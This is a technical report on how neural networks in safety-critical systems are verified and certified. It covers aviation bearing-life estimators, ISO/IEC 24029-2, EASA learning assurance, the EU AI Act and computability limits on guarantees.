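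Waymo's disengagement rate per mile fell by an estimated 2.1 per cent a month. If disengagements occurred independently, the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points, and the fall would be weak evidence of improvement. But Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that this assumption implies. Correcting for that raises the standard error to 1.6 points, and the trend is no longer distinguishable from zero. Cruise and Pony AI still show an improvement after the correction, while Zoox shows no clear change. These rates count disengagements rather than crashes, so they don't measure how often the cars cause harm.

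After a fault is fixed, an assessor can either keep the earlier record or discard it and start counting again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping both the failure and the earlier successes, and assuming that the fix changed nothing, is more conservative than starting again.

Updates make very low failure rates especially hard to demonstrate. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the requirement for safety-critical systems at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and considers AI components alone unable to guarantee this at present. This rate matches the most demanding railway level. To support it, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles in constant use would need 3.4 years without a failure on unchanged software. If the software were updated every month, the fleet would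 run each version for about 7.3 million hours. Without a failure, that would support a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 40 times too high. To count the hours of earlier versions, the engineers would need a separate argument that no update had made the system less reliable. Equal accuracy before and after an update would not be enough, since Le and Cao's ten networks had almost the same accuracy but very different robustness.

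## How standards and regulators use output bounds

In aviation, proofs about trained networks have so far been used only in a case study. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published the results in April 2023 as *IPC Project ForMuLA*. They applied formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system, to a neural network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last.

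### Estimating the life of a bearing

The bearings are in airborne equipment, but only maintenance staff on the ground use the estimates. Each estimate is a *remaining useful life*, the time until a bearing needs replacing. Collins also contributed a remaining-life network to the yearly verification competition. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists three kinds of property for it:

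- a small change to a given input must not change the estimate much;
- when the inputs shift steadily by 5 to 20 per cent from a given point, the estimate must move in the expected direction;
- if the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

The last kind combines an output bound with a specification. Engineers might require, for example, that the network estimate at most 50 hours of remaining bearing life whenever vibration exceeds some level. People who know bearings have to set the 50-hour limit. If bearings that vibrate this much usually fail within 10 hours, the proof can succeed even when the estimate is five times too high.

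EASA and Collins concluded that formal methods can help show stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of the agency's certification objectives. They combined formal proofs with statistical techniques and assessed data quality. They found that the tools need further development to handle models with many inputs.

A model's design can also bound its output. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes a model that estimates the remaining life of jet engines. Each estimate is a weighted average of values stored at the leaves of a tree, so if every leaf value lies between 0 and 125 flights, every estimate does too. However, an engine about to fail could still get an estimate of 125. The paper makes no certification claim based on this property and reports no solver run.

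According to the same paper, an airline can count such monitoring towards its scheduled maintenance only if its aviation authority has validated the algorithm's effectiveness and reliability. This applies only to tasks that don't affect safety.

### The properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2

The international standard on formal methods for neural networks is ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023. BSI, the British standards body, still lists the ISO/IEC document as current. It sets out three steps: describe the system in a model that captures all its possible behaviours, state a requirement mathematically, and apply a formal method. The result is a proof, a counterexample or neither. The standard defines four properties:

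| Property | What it expresses | How to check it | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | how far the output stays the same over a domain | solvers or set-based methods such as interval propagation | knowledge of the expected output |
| Sensitivity | how much the output varies when inputs change | the same methods, usually against a threshold | the threshold |
| Relevance | which inputs affect the output most | symbolic, logical or computational analysis, or human judgement | the expected order, or a method for assessing it |
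| Reachability | which states a system can reach over several steps | reachability analysis, with probabilities if the environment is random | initial states and a model of the environment |

In ISO/IEC 24029-2, output bounds belong under sensitivity. Verification papers often call the output range the "reachable set", but the standard uses reachability for states of the world, such as two aircraft colliding. A developer who uses sensitivity analysis to determine whether a network "stays bounded" must do so over a domain, not just on a set of examples. The criterion must also specify the domain and the thresholds, so a statement that the outputs are bounded doesn't meet the standard if it gives no figure.

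For networks that estimate a quantity, such as the fuel gauge, a sensitivity criterion often allows a direct proof that compares the outputs with the correct values over a whole domain. Zakrzewski's cell-by-cell comparison with a fuel table is such a proof. Relevance is less clear-cut, because two acceptable networks may rank their inputs differently. The standard recommends agreeing in advance how to resolve disputes between experts, for instance by a vote.

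The standard also uses "bounded" in an unusual way, to describe a domain with finitely many members, such as all 8-bit colour images of a given size. The 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1 meet this definition, but the full interval [0, 1], which mathematicians call bounded, does not because it contains infinitely many real numbers. An engineer who cites a theorem about bounded sets in a certification document therefore has to say which meaning applies.

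ISO/IEC 24029-2 refers to a related quality standard, ISO/IEC 25059, which lists robustness as one sub-characteristic of reliability. A network that always returns 0.5 is perfectly stable over every domain, so a stability criterion excludes it only if the developer also checks its output against the right answer.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Engineers develop conventional aviation software from written requirements and can trace each piece of code back to one of them, whereas a trained network gets its behaviour from data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) gives this difference as the reason existing standards such as DO-178, the main one for aircraft software, are insufficient for AI.

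EASA's response is *learning assurance*, a set of activities meant to justify confidence in the data, the training and the resulting model. EASA (2026) describes the status of its guidance in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent, and techniques such as reinforcement learning.

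EASA needs separate proposals to turn this guidance into regulation. In November 2025 it published the first, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules of individual aviation domains.

The September paper also suggests that authorities require applicants to state the system's intended function, the boundaries of its operating domain and the uses it is not meant for. For the bearing network, that means naming the bearing types, speeds and loads. Evidence on performance should cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions and feed into the aircraft's safety assessment. Collins Aerospace (2023) compares inputs near the edge of the operating domain to the abnormal inputs that engineers already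 test under DO-178C.

EASA wants to know how the applicant selected, labelled and protected the datasets, and whether they are representative. After deployment, the operator must be able to detect falling performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. An output bound helps show robustness but can't show that test-bench recordings resemble those from an airline's fleet. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways to answer such questions. According to EASA, the project's topics included the representativeness of data and guarantees of *generalisation*, meaning that a model performs about as well on new inputs as on those used to develop it.

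Formal methods can give some generalisation guarantees when there are few inputs. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, Collins presents a method that repeatedly divides a bounded input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. This again requires a reference that gives the right answer at every point. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) note that certification and standards bodies now advocate formal methods as a *means of compliance*, a way for an applicant to show that a design meets the rules.

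EASA also recommends matching the evidence to how much people rely on a tool. An AI-based tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. AI-written proofs such as Murray's could benefit from this principle, since anyone who trusts Rocq's proof checker and has read the theorem statements doesn't have to trust the model that found the proofs.

### A process standard with a ceiling

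The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in December 2026, when the page of EUROCAE's AI working group, *WG-114*, gave 31 December as the target publication date. The earlier target was June, and the first SAE ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments.

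SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of an earlier draft, describes a first edition limited to models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. Engineers must first do the usual assessment of what could go wrong with the aircraft function. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. If the assessment calls for level A or B, engineers can't use the new standard.

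The draft derives requirements for performance and data quality from the system, not from the network. It treats the model, its data processing and the hardware or software that runs it as a single unit for assurance. After deployment, this unit is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and accepted levels of error. An output bound is enough to show that an estimator meets an accuracy threshold only if it bounds the error itself.

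### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes similar requirements on high-risk AI systems in many fields. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from its environment. Other articles require risk management, representative data, records, human oversight and monitoring after sale.

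The Act sets no numerical failure rate, but Levy and Perl propose in *Bounding the Black Box* that a public authority should set an acceptable probability of failure. The Act also does not require a formal proof. A provider could use an output bound as evidence of robustness, but a bound such as "the estimate lies between 0 and 1,000 hours" does not measure how accurate the estimate is.

For aircraft, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply indirectly, through aviation law. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future rules on safety-related AI take those requirements into account. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to them and intends to extend the same framework to other aviation domains.

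The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. It originally scheduled the high-risk requirements for August 2026 in most cases and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the supporting standards were late. A European committee called JTC 21 is writing those standards. Once the Commission has formally recognised them, a system that follows them is presumed to comply. JTC 21 also collaborated on ISO/IEC 24029-2.

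### Which guarantees an algorithm can give

Some guarantees are impossible for any algorithm. In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) study a strict form of trustworthiness. A program receives better and better approximations of a real-valued input and must be able to approximate the correct output as closely as anyone asks.

A low-fuel light shows how this can fail. Suppose the light must be on when the tank is less than a tenth full and off otherwise. The program measures the level to within 0.01, then to within 0.001, and so on. If the level is exactly 0.1, every measurement is also compatible with a slightly lower level. Once the program outputs "off", it would also have done so for a lower level that gave the same measurements, when the light should be on. Knowing that the light has only two possible outputs doesn't prevent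 this error.

Boche and colleagues state the result for any classification problem in which two classes come arbitrarily close together. If a level of exactly 0.1 could never occur, though, a program that kept improving its measurement would always reach the right answer eventually. The journal version, *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025), gives a more precise criterion. A classifier is computable exactly when, for each class, some program can confirm every input that belongs to that class, even if the program runs forever on other inputs.

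The journal version also proves that no algorithm can predict in general when an approximate solution to such a problem will fail. Engineers who know the boundary can still provide a cautious warning. For a boundary at 0.1, a program that measures the level to within 0.001 can decline to answer whenever the measurement is within 0.002 of the boundary. All its answers are then correct, though it sometimes declines unnecessarily.

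Learning has a separate limit. Suppose data come from a network of a known architecture, and an algorithm tries to recover its weights from n examples. Boche and colleagues prove that for every such algorithm, every n and every tolerance ε, some network defeats it: whichever n examples that network generates, the algorithm's weights differ by more than ε from those of every network that computes the same function. The theorem assumes that:

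- the weights and data are real numbers that a computer can approximate to any accuracy;
- the activation is computable, has a Lipschitz constant and isn't just a straight line;
- the network has at least two layers, with at least three neurons in the first;
- the inputs come from a bounded set that contains at least a small ball.

ReLU and the sigmoid both qualify. But a learner can get the weights very wrong and still produce nearly the same outputs, which is all most users need. The 2025 paper shows that not requiring an exact match can avoid the limit.

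Both obstacles disappear for *quantised* problems, in which all numbers have a fixed number of decimal places. If the possible inputs are also bounded, there are finitely many, and a program can store the right answer for each. This makes the problem computable, but not necessarily practical to solve. For greyscale images with only 784 pixels and 256 shades, the table would need about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ entries, and someone would have to know the right answer for every one.

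The positive result on learning is also limited, because it doesn't guarantee that ordinary training data will be enough. Boche and colleagues show that one algorithm can recover the exact function of every network with whole-number weights if it gets a suitable dataset for each. A single example can be enough, because one could choose an input whose digits encode the weights.

Rounding a real-valued problem to a quantised one brings back the difficulty. If fuel levels are rounded to the nearest hundredth, 0.097 becomes 0.10 and the light stays off when it should be on. Boche and colleagues prove that when the original problem isn't computable, no algorithm can decide for every input whether rounding preserves the right answer.

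They infer that legal requirements such as transparency may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware in some settings, but they also call their notion of trustworthiness "rather strict". Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, not a correct answer on every real-valued input, so the theorems don't show that a high-risk system can't comply. The theorems limit what anyone can guarantee about whether a network's outputs are correct, but they don't prevent a verification tool from computing a sound outer bound, because that calculation needs only the network's weights and a set of inputs.

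### An assurance argument for the bearing network

Suppose an applicant wants to use the bearing network to schedule replacements. The software clips each estimate to between 0 and 1,000 hours, and the airline replaces every bearing by 1,000 hours at the latest. The argument could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence from a range bound | Evidence it cannot supply | Source of the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
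| The estimate never leaves the scale | a proof for every input | that the installed program behaves like the model in the proof | rounding analysis, tests on the actual hardware |
| Strong vibration gives a low estimate | a bound for those inputs | how low the estimate should be | bearing engineers, tests to failure |
| The average error is at most 20 hours | a limit on the largest error | the typical error | representative bearings with known failure times |
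| Inputs stay in the operating domain | none | how often they leave it | input checks and monitoring in service |
| A wrong estimate does not endanger the aircraft | the values that can reach the maintenance plan | what happens if a value is wrong | safety assessment of the whole system |
| The evidence still holds after an update | none for the new weights | the new network's behaviour | change control, repeated proofs and tests |

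Because rounding can change a network's outputs, the applicant has to name the software version and hardware to which the first row applies.

The rows can also be combined numerically. If 2 per cent of inputs fall outside the operating domain and the average error on the rest is 20 hours, the overall average error is at most 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 39.6 hours. The maximum error of 1,000 hours comes from the range bound and the replacement rule together, the 20 hours from tests, and the 2 per cent from monitoring. Even if this limit is justified, it may not be enough for the safety assessment. An average counts an estimate that is 40 hours too short the same as one that is 40 hours too long, but only the second leaves a worn bearing in service.
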